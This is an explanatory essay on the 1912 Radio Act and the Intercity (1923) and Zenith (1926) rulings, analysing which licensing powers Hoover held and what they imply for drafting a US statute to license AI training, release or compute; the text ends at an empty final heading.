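# The Intercity and Zenith radio rulings and the legal basis for licensing AI in the United States

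## Radio licensing under the 1912 Act, and what a license is in law

In the Intercity (1923) and Zenith (1926) rulings, US federal courts found that the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, had less power over radio stations than he had been using. Hoover relied on the Radio Act of 1912, which required most stations to get a license from the Secretary. The Intercity court held that he could not refuse a license to a qualified applicant. The Zenith court held that he could not have a station punished for not keeping to the hours and wavelength he had set in its license.

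Artificial intelligence now raises the same question of whether the executive branch can license a technology under a statute that does not plainly say so. The question is practical, since in June 2026 the Commerce Department, which once licensed radio, issued an export-license order to the AI company Anthropic. The radio cases bear on it because Hoover appeared to have a fairly strong position. His statute was about radio and contained the word "license", but he still lost because the word alone did not settle which powers came with it. An official who wanted to license the training of AI models under an older, more general law would probably have less statutory support than Hoover did.

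### The four licensing powers

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Licensing drivers, for example, involves four separate powers. The state can require a license, so that driving without one is an offense. It can refuse a license to a person who fails the test. It can attach conditions, such as wearing glasses at the wheel. And it can punish a driver who breaks the conditions, or revoke the license.

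A statute may grant some of these powers and leave out others. Suppose a state forbade driving without a license but ordered its clerks to issue one to anyone who filled in a form. The state would learn who was driving but could not refuse a license to anyone who applied. Davis (1927), in *The Law of Radio Communication*, thought that radio licensing had likewise become "a mere method of registration".

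Registration, in this sense, is a duty to report one's identity or activity to the government, and it gives the government no power to refuse. Statutes do not always distinguish registration from licensing. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the usual basis for suing a federal agency, defines "license" to include a registration as well as a permit, certificate or charter, according to the text in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. Its definition of "licensing", quoted in USLegal's *Licensing Law and Legal Definition*, covers granting, denying, revoking and conditioning a license, which is close to the list above. Because the name on the form is a poor guide to whether a requirement is a license or a registration, one has to look at what the official may do with the application.

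A ministerial duty is an act the law requires of an official once stated requirements are met, with no judgment of his own. For example, if the law says that anyone over sixteen who passes the driving test shall receive a license, the clerk must issue it. Chief Justice Chase, writing for the Supreme Court in *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), described this as "a simple, definite duty". Discretion, by contrast, is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes. An examiner uses it when deciding whether a driver with a bad record deserves another chance.

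The difference matters in court because of mandamus, an order that compels an official to perform a duty. Courts issue it for ministerial duties and generally will not use it to dictate how an official exercises discretion. In one nineteenth-century case summarized by Justia, a territorial judge removed by the President sought a mandamus ordering the Secretary of the Treasury to pay the rest of his salary. The Supreme Court held that the lower court had no power to issue it. A company that cannot get a license therefore has to show that the official had no choice but to grant it.

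Executive officials need a legal source for any discretion over private business, and in federal law that source is usually delegation, in which Congress hands part of its rule-making power to the executive. For example, a statute might forbid driving with poor eyesight and leave a department to decide how poor eyesight must be to disqualify a driver. The two radio courts had to determine from the text of the 1912 Act whether Congress had delegated any such power to Hoover.

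### Why Congress passed the Act

A radio transmitter sends out waves, and the wavelength is the distance from one crest to the next. Frequency, the number of waves per second, is the speed of light divided by the wavelength, so a station on 360 meters has a frequency of about 300,000,000 / 360, or 833,000 waves per second (833 kilohertz). A listener picks out a station by tuning to its wavelength. If two stations within range use the same wavelength, or nearly the same, the receiver picks up both at once, which is called interference. Davis noted that a voice transmitter often interferes with receivers far outside the area where anyone can make out its program, causing a whistle in them.

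Wavelengths also differ in value. White (2008) explains in *Building the Broadcast Band* that longer waves follow the curve of the earth better and so carry further for a given power. Most early stations crowded onto them. Until 1912 anyone in the United States could run a transmitter anywhere, at any hour, on any wavelength.

The Navy had wanted federal control of radio for years, but radio companies and amateurs had resisted it. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how the deadlock broke. The Senate had left the Berlin Convention of 1906, an international radio treaty, unratified for more than five years, and the other members withdrew the American invitation to their next conference, in London. The Senate ratified the treaty in April 1912, and the country then needed a statute to carry it out.

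By Howeth's chronology, a Senate subcommittee had already reported the bill out when the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, which is evidence against the usual popular account that the sinking prompted the Act. *August 1912*, a page from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a federal research laboratory, gives that account. Howeth does credit the disaster with making passage certain.

His account of the drafting matters more for the later lawsuits. In November 1911 Lieutenant Commander David Todd, who spoke for the government departments on radio, called for a law under which the Department of Commerce and Labor would license every station and write the regulations itself. The Senate subcommittee disliked both bills before it, partly because they gave the executive departments undesirable powers and failed to define the limits on commercial stations. It had the departments draft a substitute,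 which became the Act after fairly minor changes. Congress wrote most of the regulations into the Act instead of leaving them to the department, as Todd had wanted.

### What the Act said

Section 1 of the U.S. Congress's *An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912) forbade anyone to transmit by radio across state or national borders, or to operate radio apparatus where it would interfere with signals arriving from outside the state, "except under and in accordance with a license". The Secretary of Commerce and Labor (from 1913, the Secretary of Commerce) granted the license "upon application therefor". Federal stations did not need a license. For others, operating without one was a misdemeanor that carried a fine of up to $500, and the owner could forfeit the equipment.

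The Act expressly grants the power to require a license, but Section 1 gives no ground on which the Secretary may refuse one. It makes the license "revocable for cause", but as Davis pointed out, the Act neither defines cause nor sets a procedure for revoking. It also doesn't say how long a license lasts. In practice the Secretary issued licenses for fixed terms, two years for ships and amateurs and only 90 days for broadcasters, which gave him an opportunity to refuse renewal each time a license expired.

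Under Section 2, only citizens of the United States or Puerto Rico, and companies incorporated there, could hold a license. The license had to give the station's owner, location and purpose, and enough detail for an inspector to estimate its range. To keep stations from interfering with one another, it also had to list the wavelengths "authorized for use by the station" and the station's working hours.

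Davis set out two readings of who authorized the wavelength stated in a license. On the first, the Secretary could not fill in a wavelength without deciding on one, so the Act must have given him an implied power to choose. On the second, Congress had already fixed the wavelengths for each class of station elsewhere in the Act, and the Secretary had only to identify the station's class and copy them out. The power to attach conditions depends on which reading is right. Davis observed that an express grant would have been the obvious way to confer such a power, and the Act contains none.

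The "elsewhere" refers to section 4, where Congress set out nineteen regulations of its own. Some concern seamanship, such as the rule that every station give absolute priority to distress signals. Others are close to engineering specifications. If a transmitter radiated on two or more wavelengths, the energy on any lesser one could not exceed ten percent of the energy on the strongest. Private shore stations near certain naval and military stations had to stay silent for the first fifteen minutes of every hour if they caused interference. All stations had to use the minimum power that would carry the message. The regulations also divided up the wavelengths, roughly as follows.

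| Wavelength | Frequency | Main users under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,600 meters | Below 187.5 kHz | Commercial stations, including transoceanic ones |
| 600 to 1,600 meters | 187.5 to 500 kHz | Government |
| 200 to 600 meters | 500 to 1,500 kHz | Commercial ship and shore stations |
| 200 meters and below | 1,500 kHz and above | Amateurs |

Section 4 gave the Secretary some choices. He could "in his discretion" waive the regulations where no interference would follow, and he could adjust the limits of the reserved band to fit a treaty. He could also grant temporary licenses for experiments and specially authorize an amateur, in the license, to use wavelengths above 200 meters. The Act never uses the word "discretion" about granting an ordinary license. It is reasonable to infer that he had none there, since the drafters used the word elsewhere, though this is an argument from silence.

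A station owner who broke one of the nineteen regulations owed $100, which the Secretary could reduce, and he could lose his license for repeated violations. Willful interference with another station brought a fine of up to $500 or a year in prison, or both. A false distress call brought a fine of up to $2,500 or five years in prison, or both. Congress had mostly tied these penalties to rules in the Act itself. It was less clear what happened to a station that broke a term the Secretary had added. The station might be treated as operating outside its license, for which section 1 set a $500 fine and forfeiture, or it might have committed no offense.

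The President's authority was far broader. Every license had to provide that in "time of war or public peril or disaster" he could close any station and remove its apparatus, or let a government department use it, with just compensation to the owner. By Davis's account, President Wilson barred unneutral radio messages in August 1914, before the United States entered the First World War, and a month later ordered the Navy to take over one or more of the high-powered transatlantic stations. After the country entered the war, the government took the stations it needed and gained authority to close the rest. Owners got their stations back only in 1920.

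### Why the Act fitted broadcasting badly

In 1912 radio meant telegraphy, mostly between ships and the shore. A telegraph station sent a short message to a particular recipient and then stopped transmitting, so many stations could share a wavelength by taking turns. Congress therefore assigned wavelengths to classes of station and did not divide them among the stations in a class. Davis thought this was sensible at the time, when there were enough channels for all.

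Broadcasting has different needs, because a broadcaster sends a continuous program to everyone within range, mostly in the evening, when every other broadcaster wants to do the same. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* gives the usual starting date of broadcasting as November 2, 1920, when Westinghouse's station KDKA in Pittsburgh broadcast election returns. The Act covered such stations, because section 6 defined radio communication to include telephony as well as telegraphy. But it set aside no wavelength for them, and parts of it made little sense for broadcasting. For example, one of the nineteen regulations forbade station staff to divulge a message to anyone but the addressee.

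In December 1921 the Commerce Department improvised by putting all broadcasters on 360 meters, with 485 meters for crop and weather reports. White counts 65 stations authorized to use 360 meters in the spring of 1922 and 524 a year later. By the middle of 1922, ten stations in the New York area shared that wavelength under a timetable they had fought over. Where stations couldn't agree on a timetable, two sometimes transmitted at once and drowned each other out. Hoover, who began calling the industry to annual conferences in 1922, needed a way to keep some stations off the air, or at least separate their transmissions, but his only tool was a license that Congress had designed for ships.

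### What licensing AI could mean

An AI license could cover any of several activities, and the choice affects who needs permission and which existing statute might authorize the licensing.

A developer would need a training license before running the computation that produces a model, probably only above some threshold of compute, or processing power, which regulators often count in total arithmetic operations. The official would have little to judge except the developer's plan. A release license would come later, when there is a finished model to test, and would most naturally cover frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability available. The effect of revoking a release license would depend on how the model was released. A company that runs the model on its own servers could cut off access the day it lost its license. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers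 that training produces, revocation would not remove the copies other people already held.

Under an access license, the developer could train the model and sell it at home, but would need permission before foreigners, in some cases including those inside the United States, could use it or obtain its weights. This is a form of export control, for which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already grants and refuses licenses every day. A compute license would cover the ownership of large computing resources, regardless of what they run. It is the most like the old station license, because a data center, like a transmitter, is a piece of equipment with an owner and an address.

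Under registration, the developer would instead report the training run, the release or the foreign customers, or the owner would report the data center, and either could then go ahead without waiting for an answer. Congress could still make it an offense to file late or falsely, but an official who received a complete and truthful report would have no power to stop what it described.

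## The power to refuse a license: Hoover v. Intercity Radio (1923)

The Intercity Radio Company sent telegrams by radio between New York and other American cities. It had been in business since January 1920 under a series of licenses from the Commerce Department. The last one expired on November 12, 1921, and Hoover refused to grant another. According to Davis, the complaint was that Intercity's type of transmitter caused serious interference with other stations.

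Intercity asked a court for a mandamus, arguing that it had met every requirement of the 1912 Act, so issuing the license was a ministerial duty. Hoover admitted refusing the license. He argued that he had been unable to find a wavelength on which Intercity would not interfere with government and private stations, and that in any case the Act left whether to grant a license wholly to his discretion.

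On November 23, 1921, the trial court, then called the Supreme Court of the District of Columbia, ordered Hoover to issue the company's license. He took the case to the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia, now the D.C. Circuit according to the Federal Judicial Center, which affirmed the order on February 5, 1923. Van Orsdel (1923), in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc*, wrote for the court that the Secretary had "no discretion whatever" over issuing licenses to the kinds of applicants listed in the Act.

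### How the court reached its answer

The Act did not say that the Secretary "shall" license every qualified applicant. The phrase "upon application therefor" in section 1 could mean that a license followed automatically from an application, or only that applying was the first step. Van Orsdel therefore had to infer a duty to license them.

He began with section 2, which made every license subject to the regulations in the Act and to any others established "by authority of" that Act or later acts and treaties. He took this, together with the President's emergency powers over radio, to mean that Congress had kept complete control of the subject for itself. This premise is weaker than he made it sound, because officials usually make the regulations issued "by authority of" a statute, so the phrase could suggest that Congress expected somebody to add rules. But Congress named nobody to do so,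 and even a power to write rules for stations would not obviously include a power to refuse a station a license.

Two other phrases in the Act look more helpful to Hoover. One is "revocable for cause". If the Secretary could revoke a license because a station caused interference, it would be odd to require him to issue a license he could immediately revoke. But this argument works only if interference counts as cause. Davis presumed that only a violation of the Act would count, though he noted that the question had never arisen. His reading seems right, because the Act provides for revocation after repeated violations of its regulations and punishes interference only when it is willful or malicious, so interference alone did not violate it.

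Hoover might have had a case against Intercity's equipment. The Act's fourth regulation limited how fast each burst of waves from a transmitter could die away, because a burst that fades quickly spreads over more wavelengths and disturbs more stations. The limit was a "logarithmic decrement" of 0.2 per oscillation, which meant that each wave in a burst had to be at least e^(-0.2), or about 82 percent, of the height of the one before it. If Intercity's transmitter failed that test, the company owed a penalty and could eventually lose its license. But Hoover relied on the interference itself, and neither of the defenses that Van Orsdel recounted was about a broken regulation.

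The other phrase is in section 2, which requires the license to state the wavelengths "authorized for use by the station for the prevention of interference". This phrase probably gave Hoover his best argument. If the purpose of naming a wavelength was to prevent interference, and no wavelength would prevent it, he could not fill in the license as Congress had required.

Van Orsdel replied that Congress had expected interference and sought only to minimize it. He pointed to the rule giving distress signals priority and the rule silencing some private stations for a quarter of every hour. Neither would be necessary if licensed stations never interfered with each other. He added that the countries at the 1912 London radio conference had also recognized that they could not eliminate interference. The reply is convincing, because the stated purpose of section 4 is "preventing or minimizing" interference.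 If any expected interference had justified refusal, the Secretary could have turned away many of the stations that Congress wrote those rules to manage.

A provision that the court did not discuss strengthens the case against Hoover. In the eighteenth regulation, Congress barred licenses for new commercial shore stations within fifteen nautical miles of certain naval and military stations, among them Arlington, Key West and San Diego. Congress wanted the Secretary to refuse these applicants because of where their signals would go, and it specified the distance and listed the places, which did not include New York. The regulation would have been largely unnecessary if he already had a general power to refuse any station that might interfere.

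### The opinion of 1912 and the committee report

Hoover's department had known about the problem for nine years. After Congress passed the Act, but before it took effect, a company applied for a license for a transatlantic telegraph station at Sayville, on Long Island. According to Davis, the company was incorporated in New York, as the Act required, but the Secretary at the time had reason to believe German investors controlled it. Germany did not let American-owned companies run such stations on its territory. The Secretary asked the Attorney General whether he could refuse the license on that ground.

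The Attorney General told the Secretary on October 24, 1912, that he could not refuse the license. Congress had taken the supervision of radio "upon itself", and the Secretary had "no general regulative power" over it. He had to license any applicant in the class that Congress had made eligible. The Sayville company was eligible because Congress had based eligibility on where a company was incorporated, regardless of who owned it.

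Van Orsdel quoted this opinion and agreed with it. An Attorney General's opinion does not bind a court, but this one carried more weight than most because it was written within months of the Act's passage and went against the department that had asked for it. The government also had a stronger reason to refuse a license than it had in Intercity, since the concern was foreign control of a transatlantic communication link. The government eventually took over the Sayville station during the First World War.

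The court then considered what members of Congress had said about the bill. The House committee had reported that section 1 gave the head of the department no discretion over issuing licenses, and that it "in fact provides for an enumeration of the wireless stations". The committee compared the system with the one already used to document more than 25,000 merchant ships. In the Senate, the chairman of the commerce committee had said it was "compulsory" for the Secretary to issue a license upon application.

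Clearer statements on the exact point in dispute would be hard to find. Their weakness is that Congress votes on a bill's text, not on the committee's description of it. Van Orsdel conceded that such reports do not bind a court, but said he would follow them where they fitted a reasonable reading of the text. Many judges today would give them less weight than he did. The ruling would probably survive without them, though, because the text gives specific grounds for refusing other applicants but none for refusing Intercity.

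The comparison with ships also helps explain why Congress would have wanted a license of this kind. An official who documents a merchant ship records its owner and flag, but doesn't decide whether the country has too many ships. Radio channels were plentiful in 1912, so there was just as little reason to ask whether the country had too many transmitters.

### What the court left to Hoover

The last premise was the usual limit on mandamus. But every license had to name a wavelength, and choosing one takes judgment. If that choice was part of issuing the license, then issuing it was not purely ministerial.

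Van Orsdel held that the Secretary had to issue the license and name a wavelength in it, as a restriction within the license rather than a condition for getting one. Choosing the wavelength was "the only discretionary act". Within the limits of the Act, the Secretary was to choose the one that in his judgment would cause "the least possible interference".

The court rejected Hoover's first defense, that he could find no wavelength free of interference. It required him to select the wavelength with the least interference, and there is always at least one among those available. Crowding could therefore make Intercity's license less valuable, but Hoover could not refuse the license because of it.

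The source of this remaining discretion is less clear. The court had just found that Congress meant to regulate radio telegraphy fully, "without leaving it to the discretion of an executive officer", and it cited no words that gave the Secretary a choice of wavelength. It seems to have assumed the implied power to choose that Davis described. One could also dismiss the passage as dictum, a remark that a court did not need for its decision and that later courts need not follow, because Intercity was complaining that it had no license, not that it had been given a bad wavelength. But the court did have to answer Hoover's claim that no wavelength was available, and it used this passage to do so.

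The court did not decide whether the Secretary could also choose a station's working hours, which Section 2 puts in the same clause as its wavelength. It also did not have to decide what would happen to a station that ignored the wavelength he had chosen, which was one of the issues in Zenith three years later.

Later accounts differ in how much of the ruling they include. The Federal Judicial Center mentions only the duty to issue a license to anyone who met the Act's requirements. The judges in Brandywine-Main Line Radio v. FCC, a much later broadcasting case, said that the Secretary could not deny licenses but could assign frequencies, according to an excerpt in vLex's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co* (1923).

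The ruling denied Hoover the power to refuse a license, which he had gone to court to defend, but it supported his power to assign wavelengths, and he made great use of that. Until then he had put all broadcasters together on one or two wavelengths. In March 1923, a month after the ruling, he called a conference of the radio industry, which recommended giving each broadcaster its own channel as far as possible. He adopted the plan and began writing individual wavelengths into licenses. Davis describes this as following the court's decision, and says that the country's broadcasting system grew up under it.

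Rosen (1980), in *The Modern Stentors*, gives a less flattering account. He writes that the department had drafted the conference's recommendations before the delegates arrived, and that Hoover used the meeting to lend legitimacy to measures he had no power to take. The delegates declared that he could withhold licenses, six weeks after the court of appeals had held that he could not. Davis was not a neutral witness, since he had served as acting Secretary of Commerce in early 1923. But the two accounts are partly about different things. The ruling supported choosing a wavelength for a station "within the limitations prescribed in the statute". Rosen says Hoover also put commercial stations in the band that Congress had reserved for the government, which the ruling did not support and an industry conference could not authorize.

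### The appeal to the Supreme Court

Hoover tried to take the case to the US Supreme Court. On March 5, 1923, the court of appeals allowed a writ of error, an older form of appeal, and suspended its own order in the meantime, according to a note at the end of the reported opinion. The case was on the Supreme Court's docket for the term beginning that October, according to the catalog entry for *Intercity Radio Company, Incorporated. Transcript of record*.

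The Supreme Court never decided the case. Davis writes that it became moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to settle, because Intercity had abandoned and dismantled its station. Rosen says the company went out of business after several delays. In its journal for October 6, 1924, the U.S. Supreme Court (1924) listed the case as "Dismissed, per stipulation", meaning the two sides had agreed to drop it, on a motion by the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer in that court. They presumably agreed because the station had closed, but the Court did not itself find the case moot, and it expressed no view on whether Van Orsdel had read the Act correctly.

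His decision therefore stood as the ruling of one appeals court. In 1926 a federal court took a similar view in a case involving two Missouri broadcasters on the same wavelength. In a passage that Davis quotes, the court said it was probably the Secretary's "imperative duty" to license other operators in the same class.

Intercity got little from its victory. Almost fifteen months passed between the end of its license and the appeal court's ruling, and the court then put its order on hold. By the time the government gave up, Intercity no longer had a station to license. An official with no right to refuse a license can still do an applicant a lot of harm by refusing it and defending the refusal in court for as long as he can.

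The department, not the Act, set a one-year term for the licenses of telegraph stations like Intercity's. Davis reasoned that if the Act was complete and no official could add to it, the Secretary had no authority to make licenses expire. On that view, Intercity's license had never expired, and the company did not need the new one it was suing for.

### Licenses that count and licenses that screen

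The House committee's word "enumeration" points to a distinction, which applies well beyond radio, between licenses meant to count applicants and licenses meant to screen them. For the first kind, the official checks a few facts chosen by the legislature and issues the license if they are present. This is close to registration, except that the applicant has to wait for the license before starting. For the second kind, the official judges whether the applicant should be allowed to go ahead, and may refuse.

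A counting license can still keep people out. The 1912 Act excluded foreign citizens and new commercial stations near Key West, but Congress had already made those decisions, and the Secretary only had to read a certificate or measure a distance. As a rough test, a license screens if two competent officials, given the same complete file, could properly reach different answers.

Suppose Congress required a license to train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations of compute. Suppose it also provided that the Secretary of Commerce "shall issue" the license to any developer who files its name and place of incorporation, the location of its data center, the compute it plans to use, and the results of its safety tests. This command would be clearer than the one Hoover faced, because the text would include the word "shall", which Van Orsdel had to infer.

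The Secretary could send back an application with no test results, since the developer would not have filed what Congress asked for. But if the application included alarming results, he would still have to issue the license, because Congress would have required the developer only to report its test results. He would also have to license a company incorporated in Delaware even if he believed a foreign government controlled it, for the same reason that his predecessor had to license Sayville. If he refused in either case, the developer could ask for a writ of mandamus, and on the reasoning in Intercity it should win.

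Suppose the statute also said that each license "shall state the safeguards authorized for the prevention of misuse", modeled on the clause about wavelengths. The Secretary might conclude that no known safeguard would prevent misuse of the model and refuse the license on that ground. This would repeat Hoover's first defense and would probably fail too. Under Van Orsdel's approach, the Secretary would have to name the safeguards that left the least risk and then issue the license.

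Congress could turn this into a screening license while keeping the word "shall", by providing that the Secretary shall issue the license "if he finds that the training poses no unreasonable risk to public safety". Because two careful officials could disagree about that finding, a court would not normally use mandamus to make the Secretary grant an application, though it could order him to decide one he had delayed.

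## The power to attach conditions: United States v. Zenith Radio (1926)

Unlike Intercity, the Zenith Radio Corporation, a manufacturer of radio sets, had a license for its Chicago broadcasting station, WJAZ, but it disliked the terms. It broadcast at hours and on a wavelength that Hoover had not authorized, and the government prosecuted both the company and its president, Eugene McDonald. The case tested whether Hoover could attach his own conditions to a license and have a court punish a station for breaking them. On April 16, 1926, the trial judge in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* found for both defendants (Wilkerson, 1926).

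### What Zenith did

The court printed Zenith's license at the end of its opinion. The Commerce Department had issued it on September 21, 1925, for three months. WJAZ could operate "only on Thursday nights from 10 to 12 p. m.", and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. WJAZ had to keep exactly to its wavelength and avoid interfering with other stations. The Secretary could change the wavelength or the hours whenever he thought it necessary.

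Wilkerson gave the authorized wavelength as 332.4 meters, which is probably a slip. Another entry in the license gives 322.4 meters, and the licensed frequency of 930 kilohertz corresponds to about 322.4 meters. White's *A Little Bit of Anarchy* also gives 322.4. The slip made no difference to the case, because Zenith had broadcast on 329.5 meters.

The Denver station, KOA, normally used the 322.4-meter wavelength. According to White, it was apparently off the air on Thursdays for the city's "silent night", when local stations shut down so that listeners could hear distant ones. The 329.5-meter wavelength was free because it was one of six that the United States had left to Canada under an informal "gentlemen's agreement". According to Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle*, WJAZ was the first station to disregard this agreement. The government did not charge Zenith with breaking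 it.

Free wavelengths were hard to find. Hoover told a House committee that 536 broadcasting stations shared 89 channels, an average of about six to a channel, and that some 250 applications were waiting, in testimony reprinted in Radio Age's *Hoover Wants Laws to Save Broadcasting* (1926). He said he had kept order only by dividing time, limiting power, separating stations geographically and using "other expedients". A ruling that stations could ignore their assigned hours would therefore take away one of his main ways of keeping order.

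McDonald blamed Hoover for the crowding. In a statement in the same issue of Radio Age, he said he had spent weeks in Washington pointing out channels he thought were open. The department had refused to let Zenith use a wavelength that another station had offered it. Zenith had two hours a week on its assigned wavelength, and the station sharing that wavelength had the remaining 166. McDonald said he had told the government beforehand that Zenith would go on the air to make a test case about "freedom of the air". Radio World reported that Hoover welcomed a test case.

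McDonald had proposed the Thursday arrangement himself and had assured the department that two hours a week would be enough, which weakens his complaint about the two-hour limit. But the fairness of the limit did not matter if Hoover had no power to restrict a station's hours.

The prosecutors brought eight counts, the first for a broadcast on Saturday, December 19, 1925, the day before the license was due to expire. Four counts accused Zenith of using its transmitter for commerce between states without complying with a license, and the other four described the same broadcasts as signals that crossed a state border. Davis reports that some people argued broadcasting was not commerce because listeners generally did not pay for it, which is probably why the prosecutors charged the broadcasts both ways.

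All eight counts alleged that Zenith had violated section 1 of the 1912 Act by not operating "in accordance with a license", which exposed it to the $500 fine and forfeiture. Zenith could presumably afford the fines, but it would not have wanted to lose a new 5,000-watt station.

Zenith agreed that it had used a wavelength and hours that its license did not authorize. The government argued that Zenith had therefore not operated "in accordance with" its license, in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Section 2 required every license to state the station's wavelengths and hours, and Zenith had ignored the ones stated in its license.

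### Whether the Secretary could set a station's hours

The Act gave the Secretary no express power to add to the regulations in section 4. Wilkerson concluded that Congress had "withheld" that power from the Secretary, and that Congress's regulations must prevail over any license that conflicted with them.

This agrees with the Attorney General's opinion of 1912 and with much of Van Orsdel's reasoning in Intercity, but it does not fully answer the government's case. A regulation is normally a general rule, whereas Hoover had restricted one station to Thursdays by filling in a blank on its license, and section 2 said that the license "shall state" the hours. To win, Zenith also needed a reading of that phrase that did not let the Secretary choose the hours.

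Wilkerson found a restriction on hours in the twelfth regulation, on "division of time", which barred some private stations near naval and military ones from transmitting for 15 minutes of every hour. He thought the "hours" in section 2 appeared to refer to this rule, in which case the Secretary would only be recording a restriction that Congress had already imposed.

This is the weakest part of the opinion. Section 2 required hours in every license, while the twelfth regulation affected only stations near military ones. "The hours for which the station is licensed for work" is also a strange way to describe fifteen minutes of silence. Zenith's license dealt with the twelfth regulation in one clause and had a blank elsewhere for the hours when the station might be open for service, so the department evidently thought these were different things.

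A better explanation might be that the applicant supplied the hours and the Secretary only recorded them. Section 2 also required the license to give the station's location, owner and purpose, and the Secretary did not choose any of those. Wilkerson did not suggest this reading, and the word "licensed" makes it uncertain because it implies that someone gives permission for the hours.

### Why doubt helped Zenith

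Wilkerson wrote that the Act was at least ambiguous about hours. Because this was a criminal case, he did not need to be sure of his reading. Under what lawyers now call the rule of lenity, if a court has tried to find a reasonable meaning and still has real doubt about whether a criminal statute covers what the defendant did, it resolves the doubt in the defendant's favor. Wilkerson wrote that the case must be "plainly and unmistakably within the statute", however wrongful the act was.

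One reason for the rule is that people should be able to learn from the law what they may be punished for. Another is that the legislature should decide what is a crime. The second reason applies strongly to Zenith. If Hoover could choose a station's hours and section 1 punished any departure from them, he was in effect writing a criminal law for one company, which he could rewrite under the terms of the license whenever he thought it necessary.

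Under the rule, a court need not adopt every reading that a defendant can think up. If the Act had said that the Secretary "may fix the hours of each station, and any station operating outside them commits an offense", Zenith would have had no ambiguity to rely on. The actual Act was much less clear. Hoover later called it "a pretty vaguely phrased law" in a recollection published in American Heritage's *Radio Gets Policeman*.

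Wilkerson then turned to the Constitution. If a statute can fairly be read in two ways, and one reading raises grave doubts about whether the statute is constitutional, a court should choose the other. He thought the government's reading raised such doubts because of what it would let Congress delegate.

Wilkerson wrote that Congress could not delegate its power to make a law, but it could let an official determine a fact on which the law depended. For example, Congress might forbid two stations to transmit at once if they interfered with each other, and leave an official to measure whether they did. Hoover had done more than measure interference, and Wilkerson asked what rule Congress had given him "in determining division of time between the defendant and the General Electric Company". He then quoted *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, an 1886 Supreme Court case about permits for laundries in San Francisco,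 on the danger of "purely personal and arbitrary power".

The Act gave Hoover no reason to allot KOA 166 hours and WJAZ two, though he may have had good reasons of his own. The government could have argued that Congress's standard was the prevention of interference, which appears in both section 2 and section 4. That standard would explain why the two stations should not transmit on one wavelength at the same time, but giving WJAZ the 166 hours would have prevented interference just as well.

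Wilkerson did not decide whether the Act was unconstitutional, or say how detailed a standard Congress would have needed to write. He used the constitutional doubt only as another reason to read the Act narrowly, and he asked for the degree of certainty that a criminal statute requires. The opinion is therefore a poor source for any general rule about how much power Congress may delegate.

### The smaller penalty

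The next argument assumes that Zenith broke one of Congress's own regulations, the fifteenth, which barred certain stations from using wavelengths above 200 meters without "special authority" from the Secretary in the license. Wilkerson treated Zenith's license as giving that authority for one wavelength on Thursday nights, so Zenith broke the regulation by broadcasting on 329.5 meters at other times.

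But a station that broke a regulation owed only the $100 penalty in section 4, and the prosecutors sought the much heavier one in section 1. Wilkerson applied the ordinary rule that a specific provision prevails over a general one, and said the rule was especially strong for a criminal statute whose specific provision carried the smaller penalty.

This is probably his best argument. The license repeated several of Congress's regulations, including the duty to use only as much power as the message needed. If any breach of a license violated section 1, then a station that used slightly too much power would owe $100 under section 4 and could also be convicted under section 1, fined $500 and made to forfeit its equipment. Congress would have had little reason to set the smaller penalty if prosecutors could always ask for the larger one.

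Wilkerson said that Zenith's broadcasts fell within the fifteenth regulation, but he did not explain why its exceptions did not apply. The regulation exempted stations engaged in genuine commercial business by radio, or in experiments connected with making radio equipment. Zenith made radio equipment, and its license classed the station as "limited commercial" and allowed it to carry on experiments. If the exceptions did apply, the second regulation might have let Zenith use any wavelength up to 600 meters, and there would have been no $100 penalty to replace the larger one. Zenith would probably still have won, but only on the arguments about ambiguity and the Secretary's power.

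Finally, Wilkerson addressed the department's practice of writing individual wavelengths into broadcasters' licenses, which Hoover had followed since 1923. Courts sometimes give weight to how officials have applied an unclear statute over the years, but Wilkerson replied that an administrative ruling cannot "make conduct criminal" if Congress has left it alone. This is hard to dispute, because otherwise an official could create a crime by claiming a power for long enough. His reasoning does not rule out using the department's practice as evidence in a civil case, where nobody faces punishment.

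### What the court decided

Wilkerson concluded that, "under the rules applicable to criminal statutes", sections 1 and 2 did not cover the acts for which the government had prosecuted Zenith. He added that he did not need to decide the other questions the parties had argued.

Some of the judge's reasoning is broader than his conclusion. The main example is his statement that Congress had withheld the power to add regulations. A lawyer could fairly cite that statement, because it was a step in his reasoning. But the result did not depend on it alone, since the $100 penalty gave him a separate reason to acquit even if the license restrictions were valid.

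Many later summaries present the court's broader reasoning as its holding. The Federal Judicial Center says that the court held the Secretary had "no regulatory discretion" under the Act. But Wilkerson reproduced provisions that expressly gave the Secretary some discretion, such as the power to waive regulations. He relied on one of them, the power to give special authority under the fifteenth regulation, to explain what Zenith had done wrong.

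According to Time's *Radio*, the ruling left stations free to pick their own wavelengths and "to wander at will through the frequencies". But Wilkerson had written that Zenith's wandering was prohibited by the fifteenth regulation, which carried a penalty and could eventually cost a station its license. Radio World says the court also ruled that the department could not deny a license to any applicant, but that was the issue in Intercity, and Zenith already had a license.

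Radio Broadcast made a different mistake in its 1928–29 volume, where it referred to an injunction that WJAZ had obtained. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, but Wilkerson acquitted two defendants and did not order Hoover to do anything. Hoover could have kept writing broadcasting hours into licenses, though he would have had trouble getting anyone in Chicago convicted for ignoring them.

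McDonald, by contrast, understated the ruling's reach. White reports that McDonald saw no danger of chaos, because only a small share of broadcasters had the special licenses they would need to change frequency legally. Zenith's license gave this view some support, since it referred to experiments "using any amount of power or any wave lengths". But Wilkerson did not rely on that clause, and his arguments about the Act applied to ordinary broadcasters too.

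The narrow holding still poses a problem for anyone drafting an AI license. Suppose Congress forbade large training runs "except in accordance with a license" and required each license to state the compute authorized. The Secretary licenses a developer to use 10^26 operations and adds his own condition that the developer pause every month for outside safety tests. The developer stays within its compute limit but skips the pauses. On Wilkerson's approach, a prosecutor would have to show that Congress had plainly made this a crime, and the words "in accordance with a license" would probably not be enough. Zenith would not settle whether the Secretary could respond in another way, such as by revoking the license.

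### Whether Zenith and Intercity conflict

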